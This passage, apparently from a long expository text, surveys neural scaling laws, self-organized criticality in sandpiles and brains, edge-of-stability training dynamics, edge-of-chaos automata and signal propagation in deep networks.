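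Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a graph, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. On an Erdős–Rényi graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, which contains no power laws, the loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The results on a scale-free graph were similar, though the fit for model size was slightly worse.

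They then made the data gradually more like real language. The simplest version used only the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens, and more complex ones used text generated by small transformers. The average exponents were:

| Training data | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
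| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

So the exponent for model size depends strongly on the data, while the exponent for dataset size depends on it much less. These results rule out the idea that every neural scaling law comes from power laws in the data. They also count against the dimension theory as a complete explanation, since sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth space with a dimension d. But Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws only with exponential curves, which fitted much worse. The lognormal's success in other fields is a reason to test more alternatives.

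### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went furthest towards predicting an exponent for real text. Their theory applies when only the amount of data limits a language model, and relies on two measurable properties of the text.

The first property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. In their data the link falls roughly as n^(−β). A training set of P tokens also contains chance patterns, whose strength falls as P^(−1/2). A model can learn a link only if it stands out from this noise, so the longest useful distance is:

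n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its loss above the minimum falls as:

L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context. For a set of Wikipedia articles, β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265 give an exponent of 0.141. When the researchers trained transformers from scratch on both datasets, the learning curves matched the predictions within the margins of error. The theory also predicts how well a model uses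 each length of context. After the researchers rescaled the curves for each context length with the same β and γ, the curves roughly coincided.

This is a much stronger test than fitting a line, because neither number comes from how the loss changes with the amount of data. But it isn't quite a prediction made before training. Counting tokens gives β but can't give γ, because long passages of text hardly ever repeat exactly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of networks they had already trained. Several architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave similar values, which supports the estimate.

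The tests also covered a narrow range of useful context, reaching only a few tens of tokens, while current models can use more than 100,000. The Wikipedia correlations already followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The analysis treats the lowest possible loss as negligible, so these exponents are not directly comparable with the 0.366 of the 2024 fit.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may form a universality class, sharing a scaling exponent that depends on the dataset. Shallow networks would fall outside it because they do not learn to use context quickly enough. In simple artificial languages, networks that apply the same operation at every position can do better than transformers, so the class may not represent the best possible performance.

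Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, though they count this work as progress. Later work in 2026 has dealt more with fitting the formula. The original formula assumes that extra data helps a small network as much as a large one. Barkeshli and colleagues found this assumption inaccurate even for the Chinchilla measurements, where b ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 when they fitted each network size separately.

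*Skaling* (2026) keeps the formula's two exponents but lets size and data interact, as an equation by Kaplan and colleagues did. On one collection of training runs, this reduced the error by about two-thirds for larger networks and by more than half for larger datasets, but the two formulas did about equally well on the most distant extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses a related difficulty, the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different models fit the same data almost equally well.

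### Where the law stops helping

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but most developers also pay to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they deliberately train small models on far more text per parameter for this reason. The formula, with the 2024 constants, shows why this can be worthwhile. A model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss and would cost 30 per cent more to train, but each token it produced afterwards would cost about half as much.

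A second limit is the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Their formula assumes that every token is new, so it does not apply directly once developers reuse text. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn physicists about the same problem in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, because the idealized scaling laws assume plentiful data and searches for rare particles often have little.

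Changes in the data can also change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which this ratio was lower for better text. Some patterns hold across different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at nearly equal rates for both web pages and computer code. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss was higher on unfamiliar kinds of text than on text like its training data, but the gap was roughly constant and both losses improved at the same pace.

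Architecture seems to matter less than data, but Barkeshli and colleagues found one possible exception. When they changed how the initial weights and learning rates depend on network width, the exponent for size rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. A higher exponent would be valuable because its advantage grows with size. But the two sets of experiments also differed in batch size and text passage length, so the new settings may not be the only cause.

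Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1 per cent lower than Gopher's, but its MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. That score exceeded what forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and econometrics. It produced toxic text about as often as Gopher did. The formula does not predict which abilities will improve, by how much, or whether some will appear abruptly.

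Reinforcement learning is even harder to fit into this framework. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. There is no fixed body of text for D to measure, and developers care about how many tasks the model completes, not about its loss on the next token. The reward can also keep rising after the behaviour it is supposed to measure has stopped improving. A scaling law for reinforcement learning would therefore have to relate computing power directly to success, and its exponents may differ from those for text.

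### A comparison with metabolic scaling

Researchers can test a neural scaling law far more directly than Kleiber's law. They can vary the number of parameters and the amount of data separately, keep everything else the same, and repeat the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues could also build the model that their analysis recommended. Biologists have to work with the animals that evolution produced. Large mammals differ from small ones in diet, temperature and ancestry as well as mass, and statistical corrections for these differences are open to dispute.

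Research on neural scaling laws had good experiments but still made errors like those in the studies of cities and mammals. Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count changed the exponents, much as moving a city's boundary does. Leaving out E, the irreducible loss, hid a curve in the data, as fitting a straight line had for mammals. But these errors were much easier to find. Besiroglu and colleagues used a published graph to correct Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 constants after two years, while the dispute over whether the metabolic exponent is 2/3 or 3/4 has continued for decades. The cost of large models limits such checks. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable training runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

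Biology has the stronger theory, because the 3/4 exponent follows from explicit assumptions that biologists can test. The constants in the formula for L(N, D) are fitted to data rather than derived from assumptions about how networks learn. If the formula fails for a larger model, a developer can refit it but learns little about why it failed. The theory by Cagnetta and colleagues is closer to biology's, because it assumes that a model learns quickly within its useful context, and researchers can check whether that holds for much larger models.

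## Self-organized criticality and training at the limit of stability

A magnet fluctuates at all sizes only at the right temperature, and a percolating lattice reaches its critical point only when the right share of its sites is occupied. Nobody tunes a fault line or a stock market in this way. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical point without such tuning, which they called self-organized criticality. They wanted to explain both the fractal shapes of many natural objects and 1/f noise, the slow, irregular fluctuations that appear in signals as different as electrical currents and prices.

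### The sandpile model

Their best-known example is a model of a sandpile on a square grid, where each cell holds a number of grains. (Strictly, the number stands for the local slope of the pile, but the rules are the same.) A grain lands on a random cell. A cell with more than three grains topples and loses four, one to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that now has more than three grains topples too. Cells at the edge have fewer than four neighbours, so when they topple, some of their grains fall off the grid. The next grain lands only when no cell has more than three grains. The topplings that a single grain sets off make up one avalanche, which can involve anything from no cells to most of the grid.

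The average number of grains per cell corresponds to temperature in a magnet, but the pile sets it by itself. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) explains that when the average is low, avalanches are small and few reach the edge, so new grains accumulate and the average rises. When the average is high, large avalanches carry many grains over the edge and the average falls. It settles where one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that lands. On a large grid, most grains must travel far to leave, so the average avalanche must grow with the size of the grid.

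In this state the average is 17/8, or 2.125 grains per cell, well below the three that a cell can hold, so the pile is not on the verge of collapse everywhere. A one-dimensional version of the model does end up with nearly every site at its limit, but its behavior is dull because almost every new grain runs down to the bottom.

Slow driving matters because grains that landed during an avalanche would start new avalanches, and these would merge into continuous activity. Some physicists objected that this reintroduces tuning, since someone who waits for each avalanche to finish before adding a grain is a "babysitter" for the pile. The objection has some merit, but waiting is a much looser requirement than setting a temperature to several decimal places.

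### Where the exponent of 3/2 comes from

The simplest theory of avalanches leaves out the grid and treats an avalanche as a branching process, like a family tree. Each active site topples with probability p, activating two new sites, and otherwise stops. An active site therefore produces 2p new ones on average. Below the critical value of p = 1/2, every avalanche dies out, while above it some would go on forever.

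The exponent follows from counting trees. An avalanche with k topplings has k + 1 sites that stop, so its total size is s = 2k + 1, and any particular tree of this kind has probability p^k(1 − p)^(k+1). The number of different trees with k topplings is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on, which for large k is close to 4^k/(√π·k^(3/2)). Multiplying the two gives:

P(k topplings) ≈ (1 − p) · [4p(1 − p)]^k / (√π·k^(3/2))

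At p = 1/2 the square bracket equals exactly 1, and only the power law remains:

P(s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

When p is not 1/2, the bracket is less than 1 and cuts off large avalanches. At p = 0.4 it equals 0.96, which reduces the probability of an avalanche with 100 topplings to under 2 per cent of what the power law alone would give.

This calculation still assumes that somebody has set p to 1/2. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, removed the assumption by including the edge of the pile. They stopped each avalanche after n generations and counted the active sites σ that had reached the boundary, which correspond to grains leaving the pile. After every avalanche, p changes as follows:

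p_new = p_old + (1 − σ)/N

Here N is the number of sites in the largest possible tree. On average, σ is (2p)^n. With ten generations and p = 0.45, only about 0.35 grains leave for each one added, so p rises. With p = 0.55, about 2.6 leave, so p falls. In simulations, p approached 1/2 from either side and then fluctuated around it, with smaller fluctuations in larger systems. The balance depends on grains leaving only at the edge. In a follow-up on avalanche models with dissipation, where grains can also disappear inside the pile, p settles below its critical value.

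The exponent of 3/2 is less general than this derivation suggests. In a branching process, branches never meet, but on a flat grid they often do. According to *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011), the result holds on a lattice only above four dimensions. Physicists have never fully determined how avalanche sizes scale in the original two-dimensional sandpile. A related model by S. S. Manna has become the better example. Its exponents are reproducible and stay the same when the lattice changes, and a large class of other models shares them. Self-organized systems can therefore show the kind of universality found in percolation, at least in computer simulations.

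### Bak's claims and the experiments

Bak applied the idea far beyond sand. In the talk abstract *Punctuated Equilibria and Self-Organized Criticality*, he attributed earthquakes, stock market crashes and mass extinctions to it. In his 1996 book *How Nature Works*, he extended it to the brain, arguing that a signal would die out in a subcritical brain and set off an explosion of activity in a supercritical one. *Self-Organization of Complex Systems* (Paczuski and Bak, 1999) presented self-organized criticality as an explanation for why the world is complex when the basic laws of physics are simple.

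If Bak was right, large disasters need no special cause. The grain that sets off the largest avalanche is like any other, and whether the avalanche spreads depends on small details far from where the grain landed. Bak and Tang concluded in 1989 that there was "virtually no hope for ever making specific predictions" about earthquakes. Watkins and colleagues point out that this doesn't quite follow, because a pile that has just had a very large avalanche has lost many grains and needs time to build up again. Its history therefore carries some information about what comes next.

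In 1989 Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel at the University of Chicago tested the model with real sand. They slowly steepened piles of it, for example by turning a partly filled drum. The sand stayed at rest until its surface reached a certain angle, then slid in one large avalanche to an angle a few degrees lower, and the cycle began again. The avalanches had a typical size, unlike those at a critical point. A likely reason is momentum, which the model leaves out. Once grains are moving, they keep going on a slope too shallow to have started them moving.

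In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues in Oslo had more success with rice. They fed grains slowly into a narrow gap between two transparent plates and measured the energy that each avalanche released. The energies followed a power law for long grains, which slide and catch on each other instead of rolling, but rounder grains gave avalanches with a typical size. This confirmed that a real pile can organize itself as Bak had proposed, but also showed that whether it does can depend on the shape of its grains. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had expected such details not to matter, because that was their explanation for why the critical state is so common.

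Watkins and colleagues, several of whom had worked on self-organized criticality for decades, separate four claims that people have made for it. The narrowest is that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition. The others are that this process causes all fractals, causes all power laws, and explains why history depends on accidents. They found that computer models support the first claim, but that no unambiguous evidence from nature supports any of the four. They consider the claims about all fractals and all power laws plainly wrong. Too many researchers had taken a power law as proof of self-organized criticality, yet even some sandpile models have power-law avalanches without the correlation between distant sites that defines a critical point.

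Watkins and colleagues still defend the theory, which gave physicists a useful way to organize observations of solar flares and other plasmas that store energy slowly and release it in bursts of many sizes. They also propose three conditions that together might be sufficient for self-organized criticality: the parts interact nonlinearly, usually through a threshold; activity comes in avalanches; and the driving is much slower than the response. But a well-known model of forest fires appears to meet these conditions and lacks proper scaling, so the list may be incomplete. They also could not say why self-organized criticality is so rarely seen when it should occur under such ordinary conditions.

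### Avalanches in the brain

Researchers have studied the brain longer and more intensively than any other case. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed slices and cultures of rat cortex on a grid of electrodes and divided the recordings into intervals of a few milliseconds. They defined an avalanche as a run of active intervals between two silent ones. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent near 3/2, and durations followed one with an exponent near 2, as in a critical branching process. A branching process is a more plausible model for cortex than for a flat pile of sand, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and so branches meet less often. *Critical Scaling and Metabolic Regulation in a Ginzburg–Landau Theory of Cognitive Dynamics* (2026) still explains the cortical exponent this way.

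Other groups then looked for avalanches in living brains. *May the 4C's be with you* lists reports of them in awake primates and in magnetic recordings of resting people. In *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, Hesse and Gross (2014) considered the evidence consistent for cultures, slices and anaesthetized animals but not for awake animals and humans.

The most serious challenge came in 2017, when Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that model networks far from any critical point can produce the same power laws. They then replaced the neurons with independent random units that shared only the fluctuations in the network's overall activity, and the power laws remained. When activity is high everywhere, silent intervals are rare and avalanches are long, even if no neuron sets off another.

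Neuroscientists responded with stricter tests. Besides the exponents for size (τ) and duration (y), they measure how the average size of an avalanche grows with its duration T, as T^γ. At a critical point the three exponents should satisfy:

γ = (y − 1)/(τ − 1)

For a branching process this gives (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2. The neuroscientist Keith Hengen, in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), says that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise" and calls this relation the only true signature of criticality. But the relation also follows algebraically whenever durations have a power-law distribution and size depends closely on duration, whatever the cause. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) applied the full set of tests from a recent paper to two noncritical systems, and both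 passed. The review *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* accepts their conclusion that the relation has not been shown to be either sufficient or necessary for criticality.

*Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* compared the average shapes of short and long avalanches, which should match after rescaling. It also corrected for the many neurons that the electrodes miss, and found that in most recordings each active neuron activated about one other. These results disappeared when the researchers randomized the data, which rules out chance. But randomizing can also remove the shared fluctuations that Touboul and Destexhe had proposed as the cause.

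Many researchers now make the weaker claim that brains stay near the critical point without being exactly at it. *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) reports this shift among physicists. The weaker claim fits more of the evidence, but it is hard to test unless someone specifies how near the critical point brains should be.

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025), Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew go further and propose that development, learning and sleep all return the brain to criticality, much as the body returns to a normal temperature. They reviewed 143 datasets and attributed the long controversy to a choice of method. They also argue that a principle shared by many brain functions could help with diagnosis, since many disorders disrupt many of those functions at once. Hengen says that brain scans can now measure how close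 a brain is to criticality.

The best evidence for a set point comes from disturbing the brain and watching it recover. When researchers covered one of a rat's eyes, its visual cortex moved away from the critical state and returned after about two days. Hengen's group reported in 2019 that this return came more than 30 hours before the neurons' firing rates recovered, so it was probably not just a side effect of firing rates returning to normal. Sleep deprivation also moves people's brains away from the critical state, and a night's sleep moves them back towards it.

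These experiments show that the brain regulates something, which a single power law could not show. They do not settle whether it regulates its distance from a critical point, because the measurement relies on the disputed statistics. Shew and Hengen have developed new measures, partly to reassess earlier negative findings, but the choice of method remains a problem. The editorial *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* describes tests on a simulated network whose dynamics stayed the same, where changing only the time intervals or the signal processing could heavily distort the exponents.

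### A rule that makes a neural network critical

Researchers can deliberately build self-organized criticality into an artificial network. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, gave each neuron a rule loosely modelled on the brain. A neuron strengthens some of its incoming connections if its output varies less from one image to the next than the images themselves do, and weakens some if its output varies more. They applied the rule to networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons. Some networks started with weights so small that signals died out after a few layers, and others with weights so large that signals grew from layer to layer. All converged on the same state, in which signals kept about the same strength throughout and small disturbances neither grew nor shrank.

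The first half of this result nearly follows from the rule's design, since the rule uses the input's activity as every neuron's target. The more informative experiment combined the rule with training. Ordinary training on handwritten digits steadily moved the network away from the critical state, towards amplifying small disturbances. The rule and the training changed the weights in conflicting directions. A stronger version of the rule kept the network closer to critical but made it worse at recognizing digits. Training without the rule gave the highest accuracy, so the task did not need criticality, at least in this experiment.

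### Sharpness and the limit 2/η

Training does approach a different boundary without an added rule. This boundary concerns how gradient descent moves through parameter space, rather than how signals pass through layers.

Suppose the loss has a single parameter w and the shape of a simple bowl, L = ½Sw², where S is the curvature. The slope is Sw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

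w_new = w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w

The parameter approaches the bottom of the bowl only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be less than 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit on S is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w switches sides of the bowl but gets closer to the bottom. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started. The one-parameter network with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6 has a curvature of 8, so its learning rate has to stay below 0.25, which is why a rate of 0.05 reduced its loss and a rate of 0.3 increased it.

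A real network has a different curvature in each direction. The largest of these curvatures is called its sharpness, and the usual theory assumed that training works because sharpness stays below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, and found that it tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. In one image-recognition network trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to over 2,200.

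With η = 0.01, sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to jump from side to side along the sharpest direction, as they would in the simple bowl. About 215 steps later, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss still kept falling over the long run, with many short-term rises, rather than growing without limit as the simple theory predicts. Sharpness meanwhile stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

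They also tested whether the learning rate was limiting sharpness. They trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then lowered η to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. With momentum, a common variant in which each step also carries over a share β of the previous one, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 this predicts a limit of 380, and sharpness levelled off there too.

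Training with a very small learning rate avoids the edge but takes much longer. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. Sharpness also rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with one common loss function it drops at the end of training. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the sharpness of two-layer networks often ends well below the limit.

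### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what keeps sharpness near the limit. Picture a valley that becomes narrower in one direction, v, so that its walls have a curvature S(v). At a distance x from the valley floor, the loss is higher by ½S(v)x², and the slope of this extra loss along v is:

½x² · S′(v)

Gradient descent moves down this slope, towards the wider part of the valley. The effect vanishes on the valley floor, where x is zero, and becomes four times as strong when the jumps from wall to wall double in size. The simple bowl doesn't have this effect because its curvature is the same everywhere.

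Let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two equations then describe the process approximately:

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly training tends to increase sharpness, and β measures how steeply sharpness varies across the parameters. At first x is tiny and y rises steadily. Once y is positive, the jumps grow. When x exceeds √(2α/β), sharpness begins to fall, as the second equation shows. After sharpness drops below the limit, the jumps shrink and the cycle begins again. Damian and colleagues show that a smoothed version of these equations is the classical predator-prey model, in which predators multiply when prey are plentiful and then reduce the number of prey.

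Their analysis assumes that only one direction has reached the limit. Usually several have, and the jumps then affect each other in complicated, often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, a paper presented at a conference in 2025, avoid following each jump by averaging over them. The jumps cancel out on average, but their squares don't, so the averaged path follows this slope:

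∇L + ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the average squared size of the jumps. They find its value by requiring sharpness to stay exactly at 2/η. With one unstable direction, the result is:

σ² = 2α/β

This is the same value of x² at which sharpness stops rising in the earlier theory. The averaging also works when several directions are unstable, and for some training methods that adjust their own step sizes. In experiments on practical networks, the averaged path stayed close to the real one over long stretches of training and predicted the size of the jumps. The averaging also explains why the loss curve is uneven. The loss falls smoothly along the averaged path, and the jumps add a fluctuating amount to it.

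Training is analogous to the sandpile, but no common theory covers both. In each, a slow process pushes the system towards a limit, and a faster response pushes it back once it gets there. But 2/η is a limit of stability, not a critical point in the physicist's sense. The theory of training at this limit does not require the size of the jumps to follow a power law, and it does not imply a universal exponent.

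The claim about gradient descent is therefore much narrower than Bak's, and researchers can test it much better. They know the limit before training starts, whereas physicists didn't prove the sandpile's average of 17/8 until 2012. They can measure sharpness directly, while neuroscientists have to use disputed statistics to infer how far a brain is from criticality. Deep learning researchers can also move the limit by changing one number and check that the network's sharpness moves with it.

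The explanation is missing two parts. First, in the sandpile, the slow push comes from someone adding grains, but nobody has yet explained why training makes networks sharper. Second, the theory covers only full-batch training, which developers almost never use for large networks. With the usual small random batches, sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen, Damian and colleagues consider an averaged theory of small-batch training an open problem.

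## The boundary between order and chaos

Self-organized criticality is a proposal about how systems reach a critical point. The edge-of-chaos hypothesis is that systems compute and adapt best at such a point, between rigid order and chaos. A computer has to both store information and change it. A crystal keeps a pattern indefinitely but can't compute with it, while a hot gas keeps changing and loses any pattern almost at once.

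### Cellular automata and Langton's λ

Christopher Langton looked for this middle region in cellular automata. The simplest kind is a ring of cells, each in one of a few states. At every time step, all the cells update together according to a rule table, which gives a cell's new state for each combination of its current state and its neighbours' states. With two states, 0 and 1, and one neighbour on each side, the table has eight entries. If each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, four of the entries are 1 and four are 0.

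Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, summarized a rule table with a single number, λ. He picked one state as "quiescent" and defined λ as the share of entries that lead to any other state, so the majority rule has a λ of 0.5. At λ = 0, every cell becomes quiescent after one step. With four states, the table is most varied at λ = 0.75, where all four appear equally often. Langton started from a table that led only to the quiescent state, replaced a few entries at a time with random ones, and recorded how long a ring of 128 cells took to settle into its typical behaviour. One series, with four states and neighbourhoods of five cells, gave these results:

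| λ | Steps to settle | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7–10 | Periodic |
| 0.40 | about 60 | Periodic |
| 0.45 | almost 1,000 | Periodic |
| 0.50 | about 12,000 | Periodic |
| 0.65 | about 10 | Chaotic |
| 0.75 | 1 | Random |

Near the transition, small patterns travelled around the ring, collided with stationary ones and changed them, so these patterns could in principle serve as signals and memory. In a larger survey of two-dimensional automata, a cell's state carried the most information about its next state at an intermediate level of disorder. Langton concluded that the potential for computation is greatest near the transition, and suggested that life may have begun near such a transition.

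But Langton measured conditions that computation needs rather than computation itself. λ was also only a rough guide, because the transition came at different values in different series of automata, and some automata jumped straight from order to disorder. Langton warned that λ works poorly for automata with few states and small neighbourhoods.

### Kauffman's random Boolean networks

Stuart Kauffman had introduced another model with such a boundary, the random Boolean network, in 1969 to describe how genes switch each other on and off. Each node is either 1 or 0 and receives inputs from K randomly chosen nodes. A random rule table determines the node's next state from these inputs, and each entry in the table is 1 with probability p.

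To find the boundary, take two copies of a large network that differ at a single node. On average, K other nodes receive input from that node. In the two copies, each of these K nodes now looks up a different entry in its table. One entry is 1 and the other 0 with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the node's next state differs with probability 2p(1 − p). After one step, the expected number of differing nodes is therefore 2p(1 − p)K. Differences die out if this number is below 1 and spread if it is above 1, so the critical condition is:

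2p(1 − p)K = 1

When p = 1/2, the critical value of K is 2. With three inputs per node, the number of differences grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, as long as they remain rare. When p = 0.9, most entries agree, so the critical K rises to about 5.6.

This argument, by Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau, assumes that the network is infinitely large and that every node gets new random inputs at each step, as the review *Random Boolean Networks* (2007) explains. Genes keep the same inputs, but *Phase Transition in Random Networks with Multiple States* notes that very large networks with fixed inputs have their transition in the same place.

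Kauffman drew much larger conclusions from his simulations. According to Horgan, Kauffman believed that gene networks settle into a few patterns by themselves, and that this spontaneous order may have shaped life more than natural selection did. The critical condition only shows whether small differences spread, not whether critical networks evolve or compute better than others. Even some of Kauffman's mathematical claims are uncertain. *Critical Points for Random Boolean Networks* examined two classes of networks with two inputs per node, and confirmed some of his claims for one class but cast doubt on similar claims for the other.

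### Packard's experiment and the attempt to repeat it

In 1988 Norman Packard tested the hypothesis on an actual computation. He used automata with two states and neighbourhoods of seven cells, whose rule tables have 128 entries. The task was to decide whether a ring of cells starts with more 1s than 0s. Every cell should end up as 1 if it does and as 0 if it doesn't. This is hard because each cell's update depends on only seven cells, while the answer depends on the whole ring.

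Packard evolved the rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It scores every rule in a population, discards the worst, and replaces them by combining parts of the surviving tables and changing a few entries at random. Packard had estimated that the transitions between order and chaos lay near λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.80. There are two transitions because swapping all the 0s and 1s turns λ into 1 − λ. The rules started evenly spread over all values of λ, and after 100 generations most had gathered near these two values. Packard took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

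Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, tried to repeat the experiment. They ran the algorithm 30 times, with 100 rules in each run, on rings of 149 cells. In every generation they tested each rule on 300 new starting patterns and scored it by the share of cells that ended in the correct state. They then kept the best 50 rules and bred 50 new ones.

After 100 generations, the rules had clustered near λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.57. A companion paper, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber's *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, reports that about 66 per cent of Packard's final rules were in the bands around the two transitions, compared with only five of the 3,000 rules in the new experiment.

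Good rules should have a λ near 1/2 because of the task itself. If a rule's λ is below 1/2, more than half of its entries are 0, so the rule must reduce the number of 1s in some starting patterns that have a majority of 1s. This may turn the majority into a minority and give the wrong answer. A λ above 1/2 causes the opposite error. A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand for another purpose has a λ of exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

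Chance pushes the rules in the same direction, because far more tables have about half 1s than any other proportion. When Mitchell and colleagues switched off selection, the population still drifted towards λ = 1/2 within about ten generations. Selection did produce the two separate peaks. The evolved rules expanded either large blocks of 1s or large blocks of 0s. A rule that expands blocks of 1s is less likely to create such a block by mistake if its λ is slightly below 1/2.

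Mitchell and colleagues could not fully explain Packard's result. They did not have all his settings, and adding a penalty for rules that were too similar, as he had done, made little difference. They suspected other features of his algorithm, which had a much higher mutation rate than theirs and regularly added new random rules.

The new experiment removed the main evidence for the hypothesis but did not refute every version of it. Packard's automata had only two states, and Langton had already warned that λ might not work well for such automata. If the claim is that every rule capable of a complex computation has a λ near the transition, this task is a counterexample. If it concerns only the average rule, somebody must define average behaviour and which computations count as complex. Mitchell complained to Horgan that proponents kept changing their definition in response to criticism.

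### How signals pass through a deep network

A narrower version of the idea has worked well for neural networks. It concerns whether a small difference between two inputs shrinks or grows as they pass through the layers of an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Each layer has N neurons, and the weights have an average of zero and a variance of σ²/N. Dividing by N keeps a neuron's total input about the same size in wide and narrow layers.

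Each neuron applies a nonlinear function φ to its total input z. A small difference in z is first multiplied by the slope φ′(z) and then by the random weights of the next layer. The weights are independent, so their contributions to the squared difference simply add up. From one layer to the next, the average squared difference is therefore multiplied by:

χ = σ² × average of φ′(z)²

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues used this factor to separate two phases. When χ is below 1, similar inputs become more alike with each layer, until they are indistinguishable. When χ is above 1, they move apart, as the two copies of a Boolean network do when 2p(1 − p)K is above 1. The calculation is exact in the limit of infinite width, and simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer matched it closely.

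The gradient passes backward through the same weights and slopes, so its average square is also multiplied by χ at each layer. Over 50 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks the squared gradient to about 0.005 of its original size, and the gradient itself to about 0.07. A χ of 1.1 makes the squared gradient about 117 times as large and the gradient about 11 times as large. The early layers hardly learn when the gradient shrinks this much, and their updates can be far too large when it grows this much, so a deep network needs a χ very close to 1.

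For rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative numbers with zero, χ is easy to calculate. The slope is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Random weights make the two equally likely, so the average squared slope is 1/2 and χ = σ²/2. Setting χ to 1 gives σ² = 2, and therefore:

variance of each weight = 2/N

In a layer of 512 neurons, the weights should have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With half this variance, χ would be 1/2, and 50 layers would reduce the squared gradient by a factor of about 10^15. Engineers already used this rule, known as He initialization after a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, so in this case the theory explained an existing practice. For functions such as tanh, which flatten for large inputs, the slope depends on the size of the signal, so the critical variance also depends on the biases, the random constants that the neurons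 add to their sums.

### Tests on very deep networks

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about how deep a network can be before training fails. In the ordered phase, the similarity between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially, over a typical number of layers:

ξ = −1/ln χ

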